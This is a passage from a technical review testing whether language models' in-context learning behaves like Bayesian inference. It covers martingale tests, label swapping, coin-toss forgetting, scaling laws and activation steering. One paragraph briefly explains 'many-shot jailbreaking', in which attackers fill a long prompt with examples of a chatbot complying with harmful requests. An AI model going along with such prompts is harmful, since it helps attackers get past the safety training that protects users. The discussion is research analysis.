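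No computer can carry out this method exactly, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to identify them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, which determines how long each program is. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether the method justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, or is a suitable ideal for machine learning.

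Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate a limited version of Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs on a simple universal machine for up to 1,000 steps each and had the networks predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. By the cross-entropy theorem, the ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction with the same limits on running time and length. The researchers couldn't calculate its forecasts, so they compared the networks' loss with a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had lower loss than this bound, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks made larger errors on outputs from longer programs.

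Grau-Moya and colleagues could compare models exactly with the Bayes-optimal predictor on a simpler kind of data, Markov sequences in which the number of earlier symbols that matter varies. A large transformer trained on these sequences matched this predictor at the training length of 256 symbols, but did badly at 1,024. LSTMs did better on the longer sequences. Transformers trained only on program outputs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models might be a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. Their experiments support this only weakly, because the transfer to other tasks was small and the one exact match was on a much narrower class of sequences.

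### Why the two posteriors are independent

The programs in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment are latent tasks, so each network approximated a posterior over tasks with a single setting of its weights. A system can therefore predict from a posterior over tasks without having one over weights, as the coin counter does.

Training could also be Bayesian without producing a model that infers tasks from prompts. An image classifier labels each image separately, so it would have no task to infer from a prompt even if its training sampled perfectly from the posterior over functions. The same is true of a language model pretrained on a single task, such as Xie and colleagues' one-concept transformer.

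With enough varied data, both kinds of inference can lead to the same network. A posterior over weights then concentrates on the functions with the lowest loss, and the cross-entropy theorem applies to those functions. But any other training method that reached the same loss would produce a network that makes the same forecasts.

When the set of training tasks is limited, a network trained by Bayesian inference over functions might not learn to use the posterior over those tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, a prior that favours simple functions could make ridge regression more probable than the predictor that memorises the training tasks, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' model. A network sampled from the posterior over functions would then probably use ridge regression.

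## Whether pretrained language models pass the coherence tests for Bayesian prediction

Researchers can't calculate the ideal forecasts for a large language model as they can for small networks, because they don't know the prior it acquired from internet text. But a Bayesian's forecasts must be consistent with one another in certain ways whatever the prior, so researchers can test whether a model's forecasts are too. A failure is evidence against the functional claim.

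### Exchangeable data and the martingale property

Most of these coherence tests use exchangeable data, whose joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the items. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable. With a uniform prior over the bias, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have a probability of 1/12. The examples in a prompt are usually exchangeable too, if the user could have listed them in any order.

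Conversely, the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, however long the sequence, then its forecasts are the posterior predictive under some prior. Such probabilities are called exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, for exchangeable data, predicting like a Bayesian is therefore equivalent to ignoring order. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer's output probabilities, and not just the data, are exchangeable.

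Checking every reordering is impractical, so Falck and colleagues tested a consequence called the martingale property. Let D be the data so far, and let a and b be possible items. Exchangeability means that "a then b" is as probable as "b then a", given D. Adding up over every b gives the probability that the next item is a on one side, and the probability that the item after next is a on the other. The two forecasts must therefore be equal:

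P(next = a | D) = Σ P(next = b | D) P(after next = a | D, b)

The right side averages the predictor's forecasts after each possible next item b, weighted by the probability it assigns to b. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average is 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13, which is again 8/12.

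A model that predicts streaks fails this test. Suppose it always gives an 80% chance that the next toss will repeat the last one, and the last toss was heads. Its probability of heads is 0.80 for the next toss but 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the toss after that, even though both forecasts use the same evidence.

Passing the test is weaker evidence that a model is Bayesian than failing it is evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and after each toss moves a tenth of the way towards the result. Its forecast doesn't change on average, so it has the martingale property. But it gives heads a probability of 0.495 after heads-tails and 0.505 after tails-heads, so it isn't an exchangeable Bayesian. A model that gives extra weight to recent examples could pass in the same way.

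### The first large test

Falck and colleagues gave each language model a dataset and had it generate many continuations. They used three types of data:

- **Coin tosses** with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Numbers** from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1.
- **Patient records** in words, in which half the patients had a symptom. The probability of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it.

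Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with seven billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. One statistic measured whether the average generated item changed between the start of a continuation and later positions. Another measured whether an item predicted its immediate successor better than later items, as it would for the model that predicts streaks. They compared both statistics with the 95% range for a Bayesian who generated continuations in the same way.

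| Data | Items observed | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | 80 | 40 | Departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The choice of reference prior made little difference. For the coin, replacing the uniform prior with one that favours low probabilities changed the range by about 0.0001.

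A third statistic measured a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias, using the spread of the estimates from different continuations. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. Falck and colleagues tested this only on fair coins, where all the models had roughly satisfied the martingale property over short continuations. Uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it.

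Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They illustrate the practical risk with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. Without exchangeability, the prediction for a patient could depend on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last.

They also acknowledge that a network can only approximate Bayesian inference, and that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 22% of continuations of 25 items and 63% of those of 100. The failures on long continuations of coin tosses are therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian inference. The failures on numbers and patient records are harder to explain this way, because these continuations were shorter and Falck and colleagues had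 designed their checks to withstand occasional outliers.

### Beliefs that settle after several answers

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and people rarely use chatbots to continue a list of coin tosses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same failures in multiple-choice questions. They told the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt, and read the exact probability of each option at every step. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so its forecasts should stay the same on average.

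On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average forecasts drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt contained five "seed" answers, which Kim and colleagues had collected by asking the question five separate times. They also fine-tuned the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones, which reduced the drift further in tests on 50 questions from three benchmarks. A second model, OLMo 3, showed the same pattern.

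The average forecast can settle even in a model that never becomes coherent. In the model that expects streaks, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.68 and 0.61 and eventually stays near 0.50, but at any moment the model still gives different forecasts for the next toss and the one after. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

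A model's beliefs can also be worse once they have settled. The table shows Llama 3.1's results on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

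Without seeds, the model settled on much less accurate beliefs than it expressed when asked once. The fine-tuned model with five seeds was better calibrated than direct answers on all three benchmarks and similarly accurate. Developers can therefore train a model to be coherent, at least for short sequences of answers, but the original model was not reliably coherent.

### What order effects cost

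Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a paper they revised in 2026, accept that language models don't compute an exact posterior predictive for exchangeable data. They ask how much predictive accuracy this costs. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Then

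average KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the extra error from using one order of the examples instead of averaging the forecasts over all orders, and it is never negative. Suppose the right forecast is a 60% chance of heads, and the model gives 70% for one order of the examples and 50% for the other. Each forecast has an error of about 0.03 bits, but their average is exactly right, so the model is Bayesian on average over orderings and J accounts for the whole error.

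Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on random sequences of two or four symbols. The Bayesian reference adds one half to each symbol's count. The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, from this reference after 256 symbols. The two columns measure it in opposite directions, but the direction matters little for errors this small.

| Model and data | One ordering | Average over orderings |
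|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, two symbols | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 14 billion weights, two symbols | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 7 billion weights, four symbols | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 14 billion weights, four symbols | 0.022 | 0.005 |

Order therefore accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of the remaining error. Chlon and colleagues regard the single-ordering figures as small, which they are as a share of the total loss. But forecasting 58% when the right answer is 50% adds only 0.020 bits of loss. After 256 tosses of a fair coin, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, so an 8-point error is more than twice as large.

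As with the Markov chains, shorter prompts test more strictly whether a model does more than count. After four symbols of two kinds, the smaller model's averaged forecast was only 0.011 bits from the Bayesian one, and 0.134 bits closer to it than to the raw frequencies. This rules out simple counting without a prior, but it is weaker evidence for the posterior account than it looks, because any rule that leaves some probability for unseen symbols would beat raw frequencies here. The comparison also uses forecasts averaged over orderings, whereas a user's prompt has only one ordering.

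Using a probe, Chlon and colleagues recovered the number of symbols and the number of ones from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998). When they copied the relevant part of the activity from one prompt into another, the second prompt's forecast moved more than 85% of the way to the first's. Copying random parts had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the network's forecasts depend on a pair of counts like those in the coin counter, but such counts may or may not satisfy the mechanistic claim.

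They trace the order effects to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. They restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example without changing the smaller model's weights. The variance of its forecasts across orderings fell about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024, although the loss rose slightly. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model therefore uses the same positional encodings whether or not order matters.

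Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without positional encodings, order had no effect on the forecasts beyond rounding error, because they had designed the network's output to ignore order in that case. With positional encodings, the variance across orderings was at most about 0.000001, thousands of times smaller than in the pretrained Qwen model. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that positional encodings only make order effects possible. Networks trained on data without any meaningful order show almost no order effects, so Qwen's larger effects probably come from its training text.

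The order of the examples may have a modest effect in ordinary use. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging the smaller Qwen model's forecasts over 16 orderings reduced its loss by only 0.002 nats. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong under every ordering.

### Text is not exchangeable

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that an ideal predictor ignores the order of the examples, but only if the examples are independent once the task is fixed. A Bayesian whose prior came from internet text would allow for tasks in which they aren't, because order usually matters in text such as stories, recipes and conversations. The martingale tests therefore refute Bayesian inference only under an exchangeable prior.

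For example, a Bayesian might give a 90% probability that a series of results comes from independent tosses of a fair coin, and 10% that it comes from a machine that repeats its last result 80% of the time. The table shows the forecasts after two sequences, each with four heads and four tails.

| Sequence | Probability of the machine | Next toss is tails | Toss after next is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
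| H H H H T T T T | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| H T H T H T H T | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecasts depend on the order of the observations, and after the first sequence they violate the martingale property, but both behaviours follow exactly from Bayes' rule. The model that predicts streaks is also an ideal Bayesian if it assigns probability 1 to the machine being the source.

This objection is correct, but its simplest version doesn't explain the results. A Bayesian who is unsure whether order matters should learn from the prompt that it doesn't. In 50 typical tosses of a fair coin, about half will repeat the previous result, which lowers the odds of the machine against the coin by a factor of roughly 28,000. Falck and colleagues found violations after 50 to 100 items, and order still affected the Qwen models after 256.

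A defender of the Bayesian view could propose a prior in which the process may change at any moment, as the topic of a text can. Under such a prior, recent examples should get more weight than older ones, however long the prompt is. Falck and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which a model tracks what kind of task it faces and updates this at every step. The idea is plausible for text, and it fits the contrast between Qwen and the small networks trained only on coin tosses.

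The defence becomes untestable if defenders choose the prior only after seeing the order effects. Any language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence. If that whole assignment is treated as a single hypothesis with a prior probability of 1, the model's forecasts are exactly Bayesian, because there is nothing to update. No set of forecasts could then count against the posterior account, the weakness Bowers and Davis found in Bayesian psychology.

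A useful version has to specify in advance which order effects it allows. One option is a weaker symmetry than exchangeability, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* treats as the "0-Markov" case of a wider family. In the 1-Markov case, two sequences must be equally probable if they start with the same item and contain the same transitions equally often. The model that favours streaks passes this test. It gives H H T H and H T H H the same probability, 0.016, but gives T H H H a probability of 0.064. If a language model's forecasts satisfied neither symmetry, they would rule out both kinds of prior.

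Researchers could also measure how order-dependent the training data are and use that to predict the size of the order effects. For example, they could train small networks on mixtures of shuffled and ordered sequences and compare the networks' order effects with those of the exact posterior. A simpler test of a chatbot would be to state in the prompt that the examples are in random order. If its order effects come from reasonable uncertainty about whether order matters, the statement should shrink them.

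### Tests that apply under any prior

Some coherence tests don't need exchangeable data. If a model assigns a prior to each hypothesis and a likelihood to the evidence under each one, Bayes' rule determines its posterior, however strange the prior. Suppose a model assigns a hypothesis a probability of 30%, and the evidence a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. Its posterior should be 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If it reports 50%, its probabilities are incoherent, whatever it assumes about the order of text.

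In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models deviate from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, this gap is the KL divergence between a model's posterior over four fixed hypotheses and the product of its own priors and likelihoods. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. Whether a model looks Bayesian can therefore depend on how researchers obtain its beliefs.

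In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) report figures for a similar test on models that had only been pretrained, with up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, a speaker names either Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favourite author, and the evidence is a stated preference for "social observers". The researchers measured how much this evidence changed the model's odds between the two names, and compared that with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

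Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between actual and implied changes (both on a logarithmic scale) ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen2.5 model tested. Larger models were generally more coherent, but every model changed its odds too little. For the Qwen model, the slope of actual against implied changes was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about three. Noise in the estimated likelihoods may account for some of this shortfall, because it would also flatten the slope.

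Coherence may also decline as evidence accumulates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same correlation to repeated games in which a model must infer what its opponent is like. For beliefs read from the model's internal activity, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round, and by the third turn in more complex games.

Another test uses a form of the martingale property that holds for every Bayesian. Before seeing the evidence, a Bayesian must expect their posterior to equal their current belief on average. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to models that reason before answering. If models that start 70% confident regularly finish at 80%, the change was predictable and the first figure was too low. Filbry and colleagues found that models from 2026 still break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but that reasoning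 removes most of the deviation.

A weakness of these tests is that researchers obtain the prior, likelihood and posterior from different prompts, and rewording a prompt can change the answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models' posteriors depended substantially on the order of the questions. If a model's stated posterior does not match the one implied by its stated prior and likelihood, the model may update badly or may have no single set of beliefs to update. Either would count against the claim that its stated probabilities come from one posterior.

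Chen and colleagues found that the models' incoherent, heuristic updates often led to better results than applying Bayes' rule exactly to the models' own probabilities. They infer that those probabilities describe the world poorly. If a model overstates how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, for example, exact updating carries the whole mistake into the diagnosis, while updating too little carries over only part of it.

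## How large language models weigh examples against prior knowledge

Coherence tests check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, but not where its prior came from or why some examples move its forecasts more than others. Researchers can study this with examples that contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Early experiments did so by changing the labels in the prompt.

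### Random labels

A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to 175 billion (GPT-3), on up to 26 datasets. In nearly all cases, scores fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

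Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When Min and colleagues removed either the inputs or the labels, the model performed about as well as it did with no examples, or worse. They infer that the model mainly learns from the examples what kind of text and labels to expect, and that it learned the link between a review and its label in pretraining.

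This result fitted the posterior account, in which examples locate a skill the model already has. It could also support a sceptic's view, because the models seemed to ignore what the examples were supposed to teach. Min and colleagues warn that in-context learning may fail on a task whose labels follow a rule absent from pretraining. They also report that some effects were larger than the averages. The largest was a drop of nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

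A small drop in accuracy can also hide a large change in confidence. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a 90% probability that the labels are right 95% of the time, and a 10% probability that each label is a coin toss. If 8 of the 16 labels are right, that split is about 590,000 times more likely under coin tosses. The Bayesian becomes almost certain that the labels are random and gives the correct label for the new review a probability barely above 50%. That label is still the more probable one, so the Bayesian's accuracy doesn't change. Min and colleagues scored only the most probable answer, so their result cannot show whether random labels made the models less certain.

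### Swapped and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, made the contradiction stronger by swapping the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked "negative" and vice versa. Each prompt had 16 examples of each class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the swapped labels should score far below 50%.

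The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. Reversing every answer would have taken it to 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested is one that Wei and colleagues class as small, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

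In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose ordinary meanings don't help with the task. Accuracy fell only slightly in large models but much more in small ones. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

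Instruction tuning had mixed effects. The smallest tuned PaLM did 9.6 points better than the untuned version when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With swapped labels, no tuned PaLM scored below chance, whereas an untuned one fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. This can't be true of every kind of tuning, because text-davinci-002, which belongs to a tuned family of models, followed the swapped labels.

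*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) measured the models' probabilities as well as their accuracy, averaging over 100 runs. Even with the largest number of examples tested, the models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with the usual ones, so their earlier associations persisted. Filbry and colleagues also cite this paper as finding that an example's influence depends on its position in the prompt.

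*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) presents learning from swapped and meaningless labels as consistent with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian who considers swapped labels unlikely would keep to the usual meanings at first and switch once the evidence was strong enough. This could also explain the effect of model size. Suppose the prior probability of swapped labels is one in a million and the prompt contains 32 examples. If a small model recognises the sentiment of a review 70% of the time, about 22 examples favour swapping and 10 count against it. Each example changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so the odds on swapping rise about 26,000-fold, which isn't enough to overcome the prior. If a large model is right 90% of the time, the split is about 29 to 3 and each example changes the odds by a factor of 9. The odds then rise by a factor of more than 10²⁴, so the large model switches even though it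 has the same prior as the small one.

This explanation is weak because it came after the results. Researchers had already used the posterior account to explain the finding that labels hardly matter, and they then used it to explain the finding that they do. To test the explanation, researchers would have to estimate each model's accuracy and its prior for swapped labels first, then predict how many examples it needs.

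The pattern-matching hypothesis fits the small models but fails for the large ones, since ordinary text rarely calls a good review "negative" or "foo". Even if the large models find the most similar review in the prompt and copy its label, that wouldn't support the hypothesis, because the match is within the prompt, as with induction heads.

### Biased coins

Researchers can calculate how far a model's forecast of coin tosses should move if they specify the prior. This is harder with film reviews, which have no known posterior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first measured the probabilities that several small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" without any examples. They used 50 wordings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads.

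The researchers next stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time". Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%. If an instruction counts as direct evidence about the task, the untuned models gave that evidence almost no weight.

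Examples worked much better. As few as three tosses brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although some error remained even after 100. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models didn't do better, and the largest was generally worse than the smaller ones.

To see how the forecasts changed toss by toss, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the probability of heads was 75% for the first 50 tosses and 25% for the next 50. They compared each model with a modified Bayesian that gradually forgets. It keeps a running count of heads, h, and of tails, t, which start at values set by the prior. At each toss it multiplies both counts by γ and then adds one to the count for the side that came up. Its forecast for heads is

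h / (h + t)

With γ = 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. Gupta and colleagues found the value of γ that best fitted each model. In a long sequence, the latest toss has a share of 1 − γ in the forecast. The table shows this share for three pairs of models.

| Model | Fitted γ | Share of the latest toss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
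| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 0.31 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.91 | 9% |

After 100 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior and no forgetting would base about 1% of the forecast on the latest toss. At γ = 0.31, two thirds of the forecast depends on that toss, so Gupta and colleagues are too generous when they describe the models as making Bayesian updates with a "slight discount factor". Even the tuned Mistral model behaves much like the earlier forecaster who moves a tenth of the way towards each result, and that forecaster isn't a Bayesian who treats the tosses as exchangeable.

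Some forgetting is reasonable, because the coin changes halfway through. But a Bayesian who expected one change in 100 tosses would remember far more than the last one or two tosses.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is plausible for short prompts, where the preference for heads has barely faded. But poor priors can't explain errors after many tosses, because the model discounts its prior along with the old tosses. Even at γ = 0.91, less than 1% of the prior's original weight remains after 50 tosses. Later errors must come largely from the updating, which fits the order effects that Falck and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues found in other models.

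### Functions of one or more numbers

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can learn whole curves from examples, rather than a single unknown quantity as with a coin. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, the priors over functions that Müller and colleagues used for their networks. A formula called the kernel determines how similar a function's values are at nearby inputs, and so whether the function is smooth or jagged.

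Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions from each of four kernels, two smooth and two jagged. The functions took between one and four input numbers. Each prompt contained up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The main experiments used Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Akata and colleagues compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression, which is the Bayesian solution if it uses the right kernel, and with those of a method that copied the output of the nearest example.

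The models' errors fell with more examples and generally approached those of the Gaussian process. The models' errors were also well below those expected from copying. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one did not do significantly better than the 14-billion one.

A model could match or beat the copying method without learning anything about the curve, by always answering zero. According to the paper, the function values and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. A copied output contains the example's noise, and the target has noise of its own, so the variance of the error is at least 0.002. Always answering zero gives a variance of exactly 0.002. Even a model that knew the function perfectly would have an average error only 29% lower than one that always answered zero, because the noise would remain.

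With few examples, the models did better than the Gaussian process on the most changeable functions. On average, no method can beat exact Bayesian inference with the right prior, so either the Gaussian process fell short of that ideal or the difference was due to chance.

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' prior over functions by calculating how probable the models' predictions would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. The most jagged kernel fitted best. To check the method, they applied it to a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel in place of the language model. The analysis again favoured the jagged kernel, because jagged kernels allow for a wider range of predictions. When they corrected for this, smoother kernels fitted the models' predictions better in some cases, but the predictions still showed a bias towards functions that vary over short distances.

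Fine-tuning on smooth functions, through either supervised training or reinforcement learning, made the models' predictions more probable under smooth kernels. Some evidence suggested that the effects of reinforcement learning carried over better to other functions. Developers can therefore alter a model's effective prior for numerical tasks with modest further training.

### A formula for learning from examples

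If in-context learning is Bayesian, Bayes' rule should predict the shape of the whole learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a formula. For one task and its alternatives, the probability that the model gives to a correct next example after n examples is

[P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the task and ρ₋ is that of the alternatives. P₊ is the probability of one of the task's examples under the task itself, and P₋ is its probability under the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each example, with K = 1 for an ideal Bayesian.

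In the earlier case, where further training had cut the prior probability of task B to 0.001, P₊ is 0.8 and P₋ is 0.2. With K = 1, the formula gives a probability for an example of B that rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.50 after five examples and 0.79 after eight. If K were 0.5, the same rise would take twice as many examples.

Arora and colleagues compared the formula with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. They first used small transformers trained on data like Xie and colleagues' GINC, then seven tuned language models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the average probability.

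| Formula | Synthetic data, whole curve | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% | Large models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The middle column is the best evidence for the Bayesian formula, since many curves can fit existing data and still predict later data badly. The formula also correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts in the synthetic data, but that data came from a mixture of distinct tasks, as the formula assumes. For the large models, the four formulas did about equally well, which is why Arora and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

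Their formula can also help show whether later training changes only a model's prior. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the estimated prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples of such behaviour in the prompt, the posterior still rose close to its maximum. Attackers exploit this effect in "many-shot jailbreaking", where they fill a long prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests.

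In the experiments on small transformers, light fine-tuning on one concept mainly shifted the prior towards it. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the model's probabilities for correct examples of the other concepts. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two outputs, lowered the probabilities of correct examples even for the favoured concept, and with enough of it all four formulas fitted worse. A change of prior therefore describes light tuning well, but not all tuning.

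### Examples and activations as one belief

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without altering the prompt or the weights. In activation steering, they add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal activity. To make one for narcissism, for example, they average the activity for narcissistic answers and subtract the average for the opposite answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and examples both shift a single belief about which behaviour is called for. The log odds of the behaviour are

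log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b represents the prior, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α determine how evidence accumulates. This γ is not the forgetting factor from the coin experiments. For an exact Bayesian with independent, equally informative examples, α is 0 and each example adds the same amount of evidence. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

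The model switches to the new behaviour when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the switch takes 36 examples. One unit of steering towards the behaviour reduces this to 16, and one unit against it raises the number to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and with the actual switching points at 0.97. A task with permuted sentiment labels, like those of Wei and colleagues, gave similar results.

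The equation's predictions could have been wrong. If steering had mattered more in long prompts than in short ones, for instance, the two effects would not have been additive. But the equation has the same form as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and its Bayesian reading is an interpretation. Prior odds and evidence add on a logarithmic scale, so the data would look the same if steering supplied a fixed amount of extra evidence instead of changing the prior. The main argument for treating steering as a change in the prior is that its effect doesn't depend on the prompt.

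Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over many prompts and acknowledge that it describes averages better than individual responses. A smooth average curve doesn't show that belief rises smoothly in each prompt. If a model switched abruptly after 20 examples in some prompts and after 60 in others, the average would still rise gradually. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, had unpredictable effects when it was too strong, and had no clear effect on some models.

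### Bets that expose incoherent beliefs

Modern chatbots can write out their reasoning before answering, and some can run computer programs. Filbry and colleagues studied what these abilities add. They first tested whether the chatbots' probabilities for future events were coherent, using a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds.

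In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% probability that China would not. Someone with these beliefs should pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.23 and returns $1 whether or not the event happens.

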